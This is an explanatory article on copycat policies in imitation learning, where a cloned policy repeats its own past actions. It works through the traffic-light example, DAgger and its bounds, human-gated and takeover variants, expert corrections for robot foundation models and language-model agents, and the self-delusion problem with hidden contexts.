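# Expert Queries and Targeted Interventions as Remedies for Copycat Policies

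## What a copycat policy is

Imitation learning uses recordings of an expert performing a task to train a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The recordings contain the sensor readings and the expert's actions. The expert may be a human driver, a person steering a robot arm remotely, or another program.

The simplest version is behavioral cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as ordinary supervised learning. An engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a model and a loss function that measures the gap between the model's actions and the expert's, and then adjusts the model until the loss is small. No part of this procedure represents the expert's goal. The idea dates back to 1964 and is still heavily used. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) calls it a foundation of large-scale robot control.

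Behavioral cloning picks the policy that maximizes the sum of log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs of observation o and expert action a, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy takes action a given o. The person who deploys the policy wants it to collect a high reward when it acts. A policy can fit the recordings well and still collect little reward, because its actions partly determine what it observes next. A robot that grasps a cup slightly askew sees a tilted cup, and if the expert never tilted one, the recordings contain no example of what to do. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts is called distribution shift. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists it as a limitation of every variant of behavioral cloning.

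A second difficulty is that sensors show only part of the world. A single frame from a car's front camera doesn't show how fast the vehicle ahead is moving or whether another car is alongside. In an example from *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a robot searching a room for an object has to remember which drawers it has already opened. The natural fix is to give the policy an observation history, meaning the current observation and some earlier ones. With two frames, for example, the policy can estimate the speed of the vehicle ahead. Yet adding history often makes the policy drive or walk worse, which is puzzling because more information should help or, at worst, have no effect.

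### The car at the light

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains the puzzle with a car at a traffic light. Suppose the car has two actions, brake and throttle, and a demonstration lasts 100 steps. The driver is already braking when the recording begins and keeps braking for the first 60 steps, while the light is red. The light then turns green, and the driver holds the throttle for the remaining 40 steps.

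A policy that ignores the light and repeats the previous recorded action matches the driver on 99 of the 100 steps. It is right at steps 1 to 60, because the previous action was always "brake." At step 61 it predicts "brake," but the driver accelerates. From step 62 on, the previous action is "throttle," so the policy is right again.

When the same policy drives the car, the car starts with the brake on. The policy's last action is "brake," so it brakes again, and it keeps doing so after the light turns green. The car never moves. On the recording, the policy's mistake lasted only one step because the expert switched actions at step 61 and the policy copied the switch one step later. On the road, there is no expert to make that switch.

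A policy that uses the color of the light but misreads one frame in twenty makes about five errors on the recording, so a training procedure that counts errors ranks it below the policy that repeats its previous action. On the road, it would jerk slightly at the red light and hesitate a little on green, but it would get the car across the junction.

Something similar happens in realistic simulators. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained driving policies on one camera image plus the car's current speed. In their data, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary the next moment, and the policies learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. They stopped too much and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem.

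### Two conditions, and two neighboring faults

A copycat policy, then, is an imitating policy that predicts the expert's next action mainly from the expert's previous actions. Wen and colleagues propose that such policies arise when two conditions hold together:

- the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time;
- the policy can easily recover the expert's past actions from its input.

Most physical tasks satisfy the correlation condition, since people and machines rarely reverse their actions from one fraction of a second to the next. Recoverability is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the policy can infer past actions without a log of them. Two successive frames show whether the car moved, and in the inertia problem a single speed reading was enough.

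When a model scores well in training but behaves badly afterwards, engineers usually suspect overfitting, where the model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. The standard check is to hold some demonstrations back and measure the error on those. A copycat policy passes this check because repeating the previous action also works on the held-out demonstrations, which have the same long runs of repeated actions. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the problem by low training and validation error combined with poor performance in the environment.

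Park and Levine trained policies for a simulated robot arm on a continuous stream of freshly generated demonstrations, so the policies could not memorize them. Policies that received a history fitted the demonstrations better than policies without one, but could still perform worse at the task. Overfitting therefore cannot explain the worse performance, but copying is only one of two explanations that Park and Levine leave open. The policy may be repeating its previous action, or a larger input may offer more ways for the situation at run time to look unfamiliar.

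Compounding error is more similar to the copycat problem. A cloned policy takes a bend slightly wide, drifts toward the shoulder, sees a view that no demonstration contains, and makes larger errors there. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length of the run. The car at the light fails differently, at least at first. When the light changes, the car has the same position and history as the expert's car did, so the policy makes its first mistake in a situation that the demonstrations contain, but too rarely to add much to the training loss. The car reaches an unfamiliar situation only afterwards, when it has been sitting at a green light for ten steps.

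Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that this distinction matters less than it seems. They attribute the whole phenomenon to distribution shift, made worse by a feedback loop in which a mistaken "brake" becomes an input that favors the next "brake." They add that cloning would recover the expert's rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and could observe all the relevant variables. That may well be true in the limit, but demonstrations of competent driving contain very few moments like step 61, and if the loss at those moments is small enough, training does little to correct the policy's mistakes there.

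### Evidence that it happens

The best-known figures come from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wang, Devin and colleagues used the game's navigation system as the expert and recorded 2.5 million frames. Their policies received the view from a dashboard camera and an overhead sketch of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one variant, the sketch also showed the car's own recent path. The researchers tested each policy at eight locations not used in training, with ten runs per location, each about ten minutes of game time. The game's own driver stepped in whenever the car got stuck.

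Adding the path improved the fit to held-out demonstrations from 0.989 to 0.834, where lower is better. (Wang and colleagues call this number perplexity but compute it as a negative log-likelihood, which is why it can fall below 1.) But the average distance driven between rescues fell from 269 meters to 145, and collisions per 100 meters rose from 3.38 to 6.49. Results varied widely between runs, so the collision figures alone would be weak evidence. The same pattern appeared, however, when the researchers drew the sketch with north always at the top. The fit improved from 0.969 to 0.853, while the distance fell from 236 meters to 97.

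Wang and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the expert's data distribution. They used "overfitting" more loosely than usual, since the held-out score improved. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reprinted the direction-of-travel results as a sign that the policy had mistaken a correlate of the expert's actions for their cause. The results show that history hurt, but they don't show how the policy was using it.

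Wen and colleagues looked for copying more directly, on a benchmark of six bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Walker2d have to walk or run as fast as they can, Hopper has to hop forward, and Reacher is an arm that has to touch a randomly placed target. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning with full information. The imitators received only joint positions, without velocities or external forces, so a single observation was insufficient. One kind of imitator received only the current observation, and another also received the previous one.

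| Task | Demonstration steps | Reward, one observation | Reward, two observations | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,000 | 1300 | 1750 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | −38 | 820 | 1336 |
| Reacher | 1,000 | −79 | −64 | −10 |
| Hopper | 20,000 | 275 | 293 | 1780 |
| Walker2d | 20,000 | 363 | 592 | 2428 |
| Humanoid | 200,000 | 587 | 565 | 4963 |

The rewards are totals per episode, averaged over five training runs. Adding a second observation raised the reward in five of the six tasks, but by far less than it might have. In Hopper, the policy with two observations still earned about a sixth of the expert's reward. In Humanoid, the second observation lowered the held-out error from 0.571 to 0.547 but did not improve the reward, which fell slightly, within the variation between runs.

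To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict an agent's next action from only its previous nine actions. They did this once for the expert and once for the imitator with two observations. If the imitator has learned to repeat its actions, they should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six tasks. The prediction error was about three times smaller for the imitator than for the expert in HalfCheetah, five times smaller in Walker2d, eight times in Hopper and nearly forty times in Humanoid. Across the tasks, the more predictable the imitator was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it earned.

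The correlation rests on only six tasks, and the measure has a weakness. A robot that has fallen over or never started also produces predictable actions, so predictability could be a result of failure as much as a cause. Some of the HalfCheetah imitators never left their resting position. The Walker2d example is better evidence that repeating actions causes failure, because the robot kept its right knee extended, step after step, when it needed to bend it, and fell as a result.

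A cleaner test changes the policy's inputs one at a time. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a policy to imitate an expert program that flies a drone, using about 5.5 million frames of simulated flight through forests. The policy's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 meters per second, but it failed all 60 of its missions. Lee then replaced single inputs in recorded frames with inputs from other frames. Replacing the last velocity command changed the policy's output by 0.85 meters per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. In the expert's data, the last command was within about 0.02 meters per second of the next one, so a policy that only repeated the last command would have scored about as well.

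### When the last action ought to matter

Some experts base their next action on their last one. A good driver turns the wheel smoothly, and Spencer and colleagues point out that dependence on past actions is often essential for smoothness, or for hysteresis, where a controller sticks with a choice to avoid switching rapidly between two options. A copycat policy therefore can't be defined as any policy that uses its past actions, because that definition would include a perfect imitation of such a driver.

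Suppose the driver sets the wheel at each step to nine tenths of its previous angle plus one tenth of the angle the road requires. When a straight road reaches a bend that requires 10 degrees, the driver turns the wheel to 1 degree, then 1.9, then 2.7, and gradually approaches 10. A policy that copies the last recorded angle is never off by more than 1 degree on this demonstration. When it drives on its own, it keeps the wheel at zero, 10 degrees short of the required angle, and the car leaves the road. A faithful policy, which follows the driver's rule, also takes nine tenths of its previous angle, but it adds one tenth of the angle the road requires.

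This affects how to read the diagnostics. In an input-swap test, the faithful policy would also respond strongly to a changed last action, so the evidence of copying in Lee's experiment is the 0.01, which shows almost no response to the image and the goal. Predictability should be judged against the expert's own level. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) does this by dividing the expert's prediction error by the learner's, so a ratio above 1 means the learner relies on its past more than the expert does. The definition holds in the hard case if it includes this comparison with the expert. A copycat policy relies on past actions more than the expert does, and so fails to respond when the expert would.

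On three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained by plain regression had the same ratio above 1, as expected. Diffusion policies, a newer kind that generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample, had a ratio far below 1, meaning their actions depended on the past much less than the expert's did. So a policy that gets worse when it receives a history is not necessarily copying. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of varied histories in the demonstrations, which lets a policy learn irrelevant patterns in time even when past actions play no part. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 policies and found that, with a suitable network architecture and enough data, long histories reduced performance only slightly on several tasks and clearly improved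 it on tasks that need memory.

When the fault is copying, a repair should make the car pull away when the light turns green. Suppose it works, and the policy now matches the human driver at every light anyone tests. The driver also had an objective, perhaps getting home without hitting anyone, and from it she could work out what to do at a light stuck on red, which no demonstration covered. Behavioral cloning fits only her actions, so the repaired policy may not share her objective.

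## Asking the expert to relabel the learner's own states

The car at the light never moves because no recording shows what to do after braking for too long. An expert would easily see that the car should accelerate because the light is green. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects such answers by running the learner and having the expert label the states it reached. It then adds those labels to the data and retrains the learner. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the method, and robotics groups were still building on it in late 2026.

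### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task alone, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recording. Up to here this is behavioral cloning.
2. The learner runs, sharing control with the expert. At each step the system carries out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert labels every state on the run with the action it would take there, even where the learner was in control.
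4. The engineer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with a smaller β. At the end, the engineer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

Ross and colleagues write the shared control in round i as π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i, where π* is the expert and π̂_i is the current learned policy. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains that this means switching randomly between the two policies rather than averaging their actions. If the expert would pass a tree on the left and the learner on the right, averaging their actions would steer into the tree.

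Sharing control helps because an early policy makes many mistakes and reaches states that a better policy never would. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds shrink to zero. The simplest schedule sets β to 1 in the first round and to 0 afterward.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space, and the learner had to steer from a shrunken image of the screen. Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the human's laps were all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of training per round, the policy no longer fell off the track.

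The other game, Super Mario Bros., is closer to the copycat problem. The expert was a planning program, and the learner's input described the last four images and the last six actions, so the learner could copy past actions. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. Ross and colleagues explain that the expert always jumped from further back, so no demonstration showed how to get free. Copying may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,250 units long. They covered 3,030 units when β was halved each round and 2,980 when it dropped to zero at once. The difference may have arisen because occasional help from the expert freed Mario and produced more varied data.

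### How much a mistake can cost

The case for DAgger rests on two bounds. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the total cost that policy π can expect over T steps. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert. The bounds differ in where the engineer measures ε:

- if ε is the error on the states the expert visits, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε;
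- if ε is the error on the states the learner visits, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. (When Spencer and colleagues restate the first bound, they print it with the error measured on the learner's states. The original measures it on the expert's, and the contrast depends on that.)

In a task of 200 steps with ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the learner can expect 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 mistakes. In the first bound, each mistake may take the learner to unfamiliar states and spoil up to 200 steps, so the extra cost can reach 40. In the second, each mistake costs at most 1, so the extra cost is at most 0.2. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because an error rate of 0.001 is probably harder to achieve on the learner's own states, which include those caused by its mistakes.

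Comparing a series of drivers proves the second bound. The first is the expert throughout, the second lets the learner drive one step before the expert takes over, the third lets it drive two, and so on until the learner drives the whole way. Each driver differs from the previous one at a single step. The total cost changes only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step, which happens with average probability ε, and then it rises by at most u. Adding up the T differences shows that the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. The argument holds for any cost in the allowed range and relies only on agreement between actions, so it doesn't require the learner to have acquired the expert's objective.

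The benefit of training on the learner's states depends on u. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. But if one early mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when a kart falls into a canyon at step 3, u is about T and both bounds are of the same order. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that training on the learner's states may bring no improvement in that case.

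The copycat car shows why it matters where ε is measured. On the demonstration, the car makes one error in 100 steps, so ε is 0.01. That measurement is accurate, but the car never drives that run itself. On its own run, it brakes through all 40 green steps, so ε is 0.4. If every disagreement adds 1 to the loss, the second bound gives 1 × 100 × 0.4 = 40, which is exactly the car's loss.

### Why the rounds lead somewhere

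The second bound is useful only if training can find a policy with a low error on its own states. This is difficult because every change to the policy also changes the states it visits. Ross and colleagues borrow a result from online learning, the study of decisions made in a sequence of rounds with changing losses.

In each round the learner commits to a policy, and the states it reaches then determine the round's loss. Regret is the learner's average loss over N rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Training on all the data collected so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over all past rounds. For losses with enough curvature (strongly convex ones), the regret of this strategy falls to zero as N grows.

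So the learned policies, averaged over the rounds, do almost as well on the states they visit as the best fixed policy would have done there. At least one of them must be as good as the average, and that policy has the low on-policy error that the second bound requires. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The guarantee assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have. It covers the best policy in the sequence, or one drawn at random, but not necessarily the last, which Santana's textbook version of the algorithm returns. Even the best fixed policy may be poor if the learner's model is too simple or its input leaves out something the expert uses.

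Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, add that the comparison is with a policy that does well on the average of past runs. A car that keeps to its lane very well could meet that standard even if it is bad at avoiding collisions. They propose comparing each round's policy with the best policy for that round's states, a standard DAgger can fail to meet. They also cite a proof by Cheng and Boots that DAgger doesn't always converge to a policy with low loss.

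### How relabeling breaks the shortcut

Relabeling directly counters copying, though none of this theory is about copying. Suppose the engineer trains on the one demonstration at the light, gets the policy that repeats its previous action, and runs it for 100 steps with the learner in full control. The car brakes throughout. The expert labels the first 60 steps "brake" and the last 40 "throttle." The data now contain 41 examples in which the previous action was "brake," the light was green and the correct action was "throttle," up from one.

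| Rule | Errors on the demonstration | Errors on the relabeled run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous action | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Follow the light, misreading 1 frame in 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

After a single round, the better of the two rules has the lower training loss. The learner can still recover past actions from its input, but these are now its own actions, and they no longer predict the expert's label when the learner has made a mistake. This works only if the history in each new example records what the learner did. Filling in the "previous action" field with the expert's labels would restore the old correlation.

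The effect is weaker when the expert moves smoothly. The driver described earlier sets the wheel to nine tenths of its previous angle plus one tenth of what the road requires. If the copycat holds the wheel at zero in a 10-degree bend, the driver labels every step 1 degree. Copying is then wrong by 1 degree each time, so the evidence against it builds up through many small errors. On the demonstration, by contrast, the error from copying starts at 1 degree and fades away.

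### When the expert can stay at home

Querying an expert is expensive, and Spencer and colleagues argue that it is often unnecessary. They sort imitation problems into three regimes.

In the easy regime, the learner's model can represent the expert's rule exactly. More demonstrations drive the error toward zero, so plain cloning is enough. Spencer and colleagues found that several standard benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 demonstrations and full observations, cloned policies scored 5,349 on Walker2d, compared with the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487.

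In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the expert's rule, and its mistakes take it to states the expert never visits. Reweighting and simulation can't reveal what the expert would do in those states, so someone has to ask the expert.

The "Goldilocks" regime lies between the two. The learner can't match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the learner does, even if only rarely. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. The extra cost of cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of algorithms that need only the old demonstrations and a simulator. The simplest version runs the learner in the simulator to find which states it visits, gives more weight to demonstrated states that the learner visits often, retrains, and repeats.

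The car at the light fits this regime if its input is the color of the light and the last action. The combination of a green light and a previous "brake" makes up 1 step in 100 of the demonstration and 40 in 100 of the learner's run, so C is 40, and TCuε is also 40, the car's actual loss. Giving that one demonstrated step a weight of 40 makes the training loss from copying match the loss on the road, without any new labels. If the input covers the last ten steps, however, the learner will soon reach a state in which the light has been green and the car has braked for all ten. The demonstration contains nothing like that state, so the problem is now in the hard regime. A longer history can therefore make expert queries necessary.

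Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems are Goldilocks problems. They prove their bounds, but cloning did so well on the standard benchmarks that ALICE could barely improve on it.

### Results on six tasks with limited sensing

Wen and colleagues ran DAgger on the same six simulated bodies, again giving the learner only joint positions. The column without queries repeats the rewards from cloning with two observations.

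| Task | No queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1750 | 2090 | 2240 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1080 | 1270 | 1336 |
| Reacher | −64 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Hopper | 293 | 978 | 1120 | 1780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 701 | 2170 | 2428 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 688 (100,000 queries) | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4963 |

DAgger worked best on Walker2d. The first 100 queries raised the reward from 592 to 701, a difference within the variation between training runs, but 1,000 queries raised it to 2,170, about nine tenths of the expert's reward. The original demonstrations had 20,000 steps, so a small number of labels on states the learner visited achieved what a much larger set of demonstrations had not.

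On Humanoid, by contrast, the policy earned 812 of a possible 4,963 after 500,000 queries, two and a half times the number of demonstration steps. Wen and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the humanoid is the hardest body to control, and the expert also acted on forces that the learner couldn't sense, a form of hidden context that labels don't reveal.

The rewards also don't show how DAgger helped, because a walker would earn more whether it had learned to recover from a stumble or had stopped repeating its last action.

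### Labels from people who aren't driving

In these simulations the expert is a program that can label any state instantly, which a person can't do. In the original algorithm, the human watches the car and supplies labels many times a second by turning a wheel that may not be controlling it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that this makes driving less safe and probably makes the labels worse, because the human perceives a lag in the controls. A driver who steers left and sees the car go straight will steer further left, making the recorded label too large.

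People are also inconsistent. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* notes that DAgger usually assumes an expert with one fixed answer for each state. But *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that humans act partly on memory and may do different things when the same state comes up twice. No policy that takes only the state as input can fit both answers, so some error remains however many labels the human provides. A person can instead label a recording afterwards, which removes the time pressure, but it is still difficult to judge a steering angle without feeling the car respond.

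In Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the learner drives until the human sees trouble and takes over completely. The human then drives normally, with normal feedback, and only these stretches provide new labels. The method outperformed both DAgger and behavioral cloning in simulated and real driving.

Other variants automate the decision to hand control to the expert. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the learner is about to deviate from the expert's action, and hands over control at those moments. ThriftyDAgger (2021) requests a takeover when a state seems unfamiliar or risky, within a set limit on the human's attention.

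Takeovers give better labels but are less effective against copying. Suppose the human at the light waits ten steps, takes over at step 71 and drives to step 100. At step 71 the previous action was "brake" and the label is "throttle," so copying fails. From step 72 on, the previous action is the human's own "throttle," so copying works again. The takeover adds 30 examples, of which copying gets one wrong. Over all 130 examples, the rule that repeats the previous action makes 2 errors, while the rule that follows the light makes 6 or 7 because it misreads one frame in twenty. The copycat therefore still has the lower training loss. The most useful examples would have come from the ten steps when the car sat at the green light, but the human only watched during those steps and did not label them.

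This calculation uses a toy example, and a real takeover usually teaches many other things, such as how to get back on the road. Still, it suggests that engineers who use takeovers to fight copying should keep them short or give their first moments extra weight. A takeover also depends on someone noticing a problem, so a fault that looks harmless gets no correction.

### Corrections for robot foundation models

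In 2026, many robotics groups start from a foundation model, a large policy pretrained on many tasks, and correct it on their own task. They generally call this DAgger, but most use takeovers. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a system for folding clothes, is typical. A person watches the robot fold, takes full control when it fails, guides it back to a workable state and hands control back. The system stores labels only from the takeovers and trains the final policy on data from all the rounds. Its developers use the falling rate of takeovers to help decide when to stop collecting data.

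In *Recova* (2026), fine-tuning on such data raised a robot's average success from 23.8% to 77.5% on tasks that included stacking rings and packing a pencil box. When the robot was drawing a mahjong tile, humans took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. *RoboPrompt* (2026) replaces full takeovers with occasional steering of the pretrained policy π0.5. Success on three real tasks rose from round to round, while the amount of steering fell or stayed about the same.

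*FlowDAgger* (2026) leaves the foundation model frozen and uses the corrections to adapt the latent variables from which the model generates actions. The paper tests eight tasks on two real robot platforms, with 30 trials per task and 5 to 20 correction episodes. Average success rose from 48% to 77%, compared with 65% for ordinary fine-tuning. On toolbox packing, ten corrections raised success from 13% to 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning was slightly better at stacking Jenga blocks and equally good at pushing a button.

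*Pixel-UMI* (2026) compares adding complete corrected runs to the training data with adding only the parts where a human took over. A robot first trained on recordings of humans folding a box and hanging up a jacket averaged 6.8% progress through those tasks. After two rounds of corrections, it averaged 79.8% with the complete runs and 69.8% with only the takeovers. Each round let the robot get further into the task, where it met new problems for the human to correct.

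That result is a little surprising, since a complete run also includes the stretches when the policy was in control, even those that led up to the failure. Perhaps most of the robot's actions on these runs were good enough to repeat. In the traffic light example, keeping the complete run would add ten examples of braking at a green light.

These experiments show that corrections make robots much more successful, but they provide little evidence about copying because none of the reported results measures how strongly a policy depends on its past actions. The takeover rate is also an imperfect measure of progress, since it can fall either because the robot improves or because the person watching becomes more tolerant.

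### Corrections for language-model agents

A language model working as an agent faces a similar problem. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of turns, and its input at each turn is the whole transcript, including its own earlier turns. A smaller "student" model usually learns the job by cloning the transcripts of a stronger "teacher." During training the student sees the teacher's earlier turns, but at run time it has to continue from its own.

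Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far students drift from their teacher by converting the transcripts of both into numerical vectors and comparing them turn by turn. The distance rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and then kept growing, even though the students had trained on the teacher's transcripts.

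In Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, the student starts fixing a software bug, and the teacher takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes the job. They keep only the corrected runs whose final code passes the tests, and train only on the teacher's turns. They evaluated a student with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. After training on 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary teacher runs, the student solved 4.6 percentage points more problems than after training on 2,000 ordinary runs. With the best mixture, it solved 40.0% of the problems, up from 31.2% before this training. Lauffer and colleagues note that the method lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee.

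Training on the student's own turns as well lowered the score from 40.0% to 31.8%, erasing almost the whole gain. This is the reverse of the *Pixel-UMI* result. For a smaller, 7-billion-parameter student, the choice made no difference. Whether to keep the learner's part of a corrected run seems to depend on the case, so engineers should test it.

A teacher model doesn't tire or suffer from lag, which makes the original form of DAgger practical again. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) switched control between student and teacher at random, turn by turn, and had the teacher label every turn regardless of which model acted. They compared this with a version in which the student begins and the teacher finishes, again with every turn labeled, and with on-policy distillation, in which the student produces the entire run and the teacher scores each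 word fragment by the probability it assigns to that fragment. Distillation gives detailed feedback but requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies selling closed models often withhold.

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
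| Student begins, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, control switched turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The figures are shares of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems solved. Switching control turn by turn beat a single handover by 2.8 percentage points for one student and 2.5 for the other. The teacher labeled every turn in both versions, so this gap reflects how student and teacher shared control and doesn't show whether labeling every turn is better than labeling only the takeovers. The paper attributes distillation's lower scores partly to a slow start, because a weak student left alone soon gets lost and the teacher then spends its effort scoring hopeless runs.

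Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's on the student's own transcripts. With cloning, the gap shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then widened to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

Teacher time costs money, so the length of a correction matters. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares short corrections with ones that run to the end of the task. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test that involves searching, the benefit leveled off after two or three teacher turns. On a set of command-line coding tasks, three-turn corrections beat the best cloned student at 83% lower teacher cost. According to the paper, the longer the teacher continues, the more the transcript consists of the teacher's own work and the less it resembles anything the student will meet. The human's long drive away from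 the traffic light has the same problem.

Language model agents can also get stuck like the car, issuing the same command over and over. Lauffer and colleagues found such loops even in runs that eventually passed all the tests, and removed any run with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. These runs made up only 3.6% of the larger student's data, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, among the smaller student's runs that failed to submit any solution, loops caused 30.5% of the failures after cloning and 22.7% after DAgger. But each percentage represents only about ten runs, too few to establish that relabeling reduced the looping.

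## When the learner mistakes its own past actions for evidence

The car at the light had sensors that showed everything it needed, but often the expert knows something that the learner's sensors don't show. Suppose a driver brakes because she sees a cyclist in her side mirror, while the recording contains only the front camera and the pedals. The cyclist is a hidden context, a fact that the expert knows and acts on but the learner cannot observe directly. In the recordings, a pressed brake is good evidence of a cyclist, so it makes sense to predict more braking. When the policy drives, however, the brake may be down only because the policy predicted braking, and then it isn't evidence of a cyclist.

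Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that leave out this knowledge and show the expert opening each box half the time and always finding the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

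### Two posteriors

Let θ be the hidden context, a an action and o the observation that follows it. A posterior is the probability of each possible context after taking the evidence into account. If the expert chose the action, the posterior is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

If the learner chose it, the posterior is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Here ∝ means "proportional to," and do(a) is causal inference notation for an action that someone sets from outside. The two formulas differ only by the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were the true context.

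This factor comes from how each run unfolds. The world sets the context, someone picks an action, and the world responds, so the probability of the run is a product of three terms. An expert picks with knowledge of θ, which makes the middle term P(a | θ). A learner who doesn't know θ picks with some probability Q(a) that is the same for every θ, so the middle term cancels out. The last term stays in both formulas, so the learner can still learn from the effects of its actions. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the copy of each motor command that the brain sends to its own senses, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

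*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) extends the comparison to longer histories. An off-policy learner, which trains only on the expert's runs, multiplies in the expert's action probability for every past step. An on-policy learner, which trains on its own runs, leaves these factors out.

### One pull of a five-armed bandit

Both groups illustrate the difference with a bandit, a row of slot-machine arms. One of five arms is right for the whole episode, and only the expert knows which. Suppose the expert pulls the right arm 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Each pull produces a signal, positive for the right arm and negative for a wrong one, but 30% of signals are flipped. The learner sees only the pulls and the signals.

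The learner starts with no information, pulls arm 1 at random and gets a negative signal. Every arm has the same prior probability, so the prior can be left out.

| | Expert's chance of pulling arm 1 | Chance of a negative signal | Off-policy weight | On-policy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If arm 1 is right | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| If arm 2 is right (same for 3, 4 and 5) | 0.025 | 0.7 | 0.0175 | 0.7 |
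| Sum over all five arms | | | 0.34 | 3.1 |
| Probability that arm 1 is right | | | 0.27/0.34, about 79% | 0.3/3.1, about 10% |

Before the pull, both learners gave arm 1 a probability of 20%. The negative signal should lower this probability, and it does for the on-policy learner. But the off-policy learner raises it to 79%, because it treats the random pull as the choice of someone who is right nine times out of ten.

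Each learner then chooses its next arm by averaging the expert's behavior over its posterior. The off-policy learner pulls arm 1 again with a probability of about 72%, the on-policy learner with about 11%. If the off-policy learner pulls arm 1 again and gets a second negative signal, its posterior probability for arm 1 rises to 98%. This learner treats each pull as evidence favoring arm 1 over any other arm by 36 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.025), while a negative signal counts against arm 1 by only 7 to 3. Together they multiply the odds by about 15, so every repetition makes the next one more likely. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. The learner behaves like a copycat even though it uses all its evidence and makes only one wrong assumption, about where that evidence came from.

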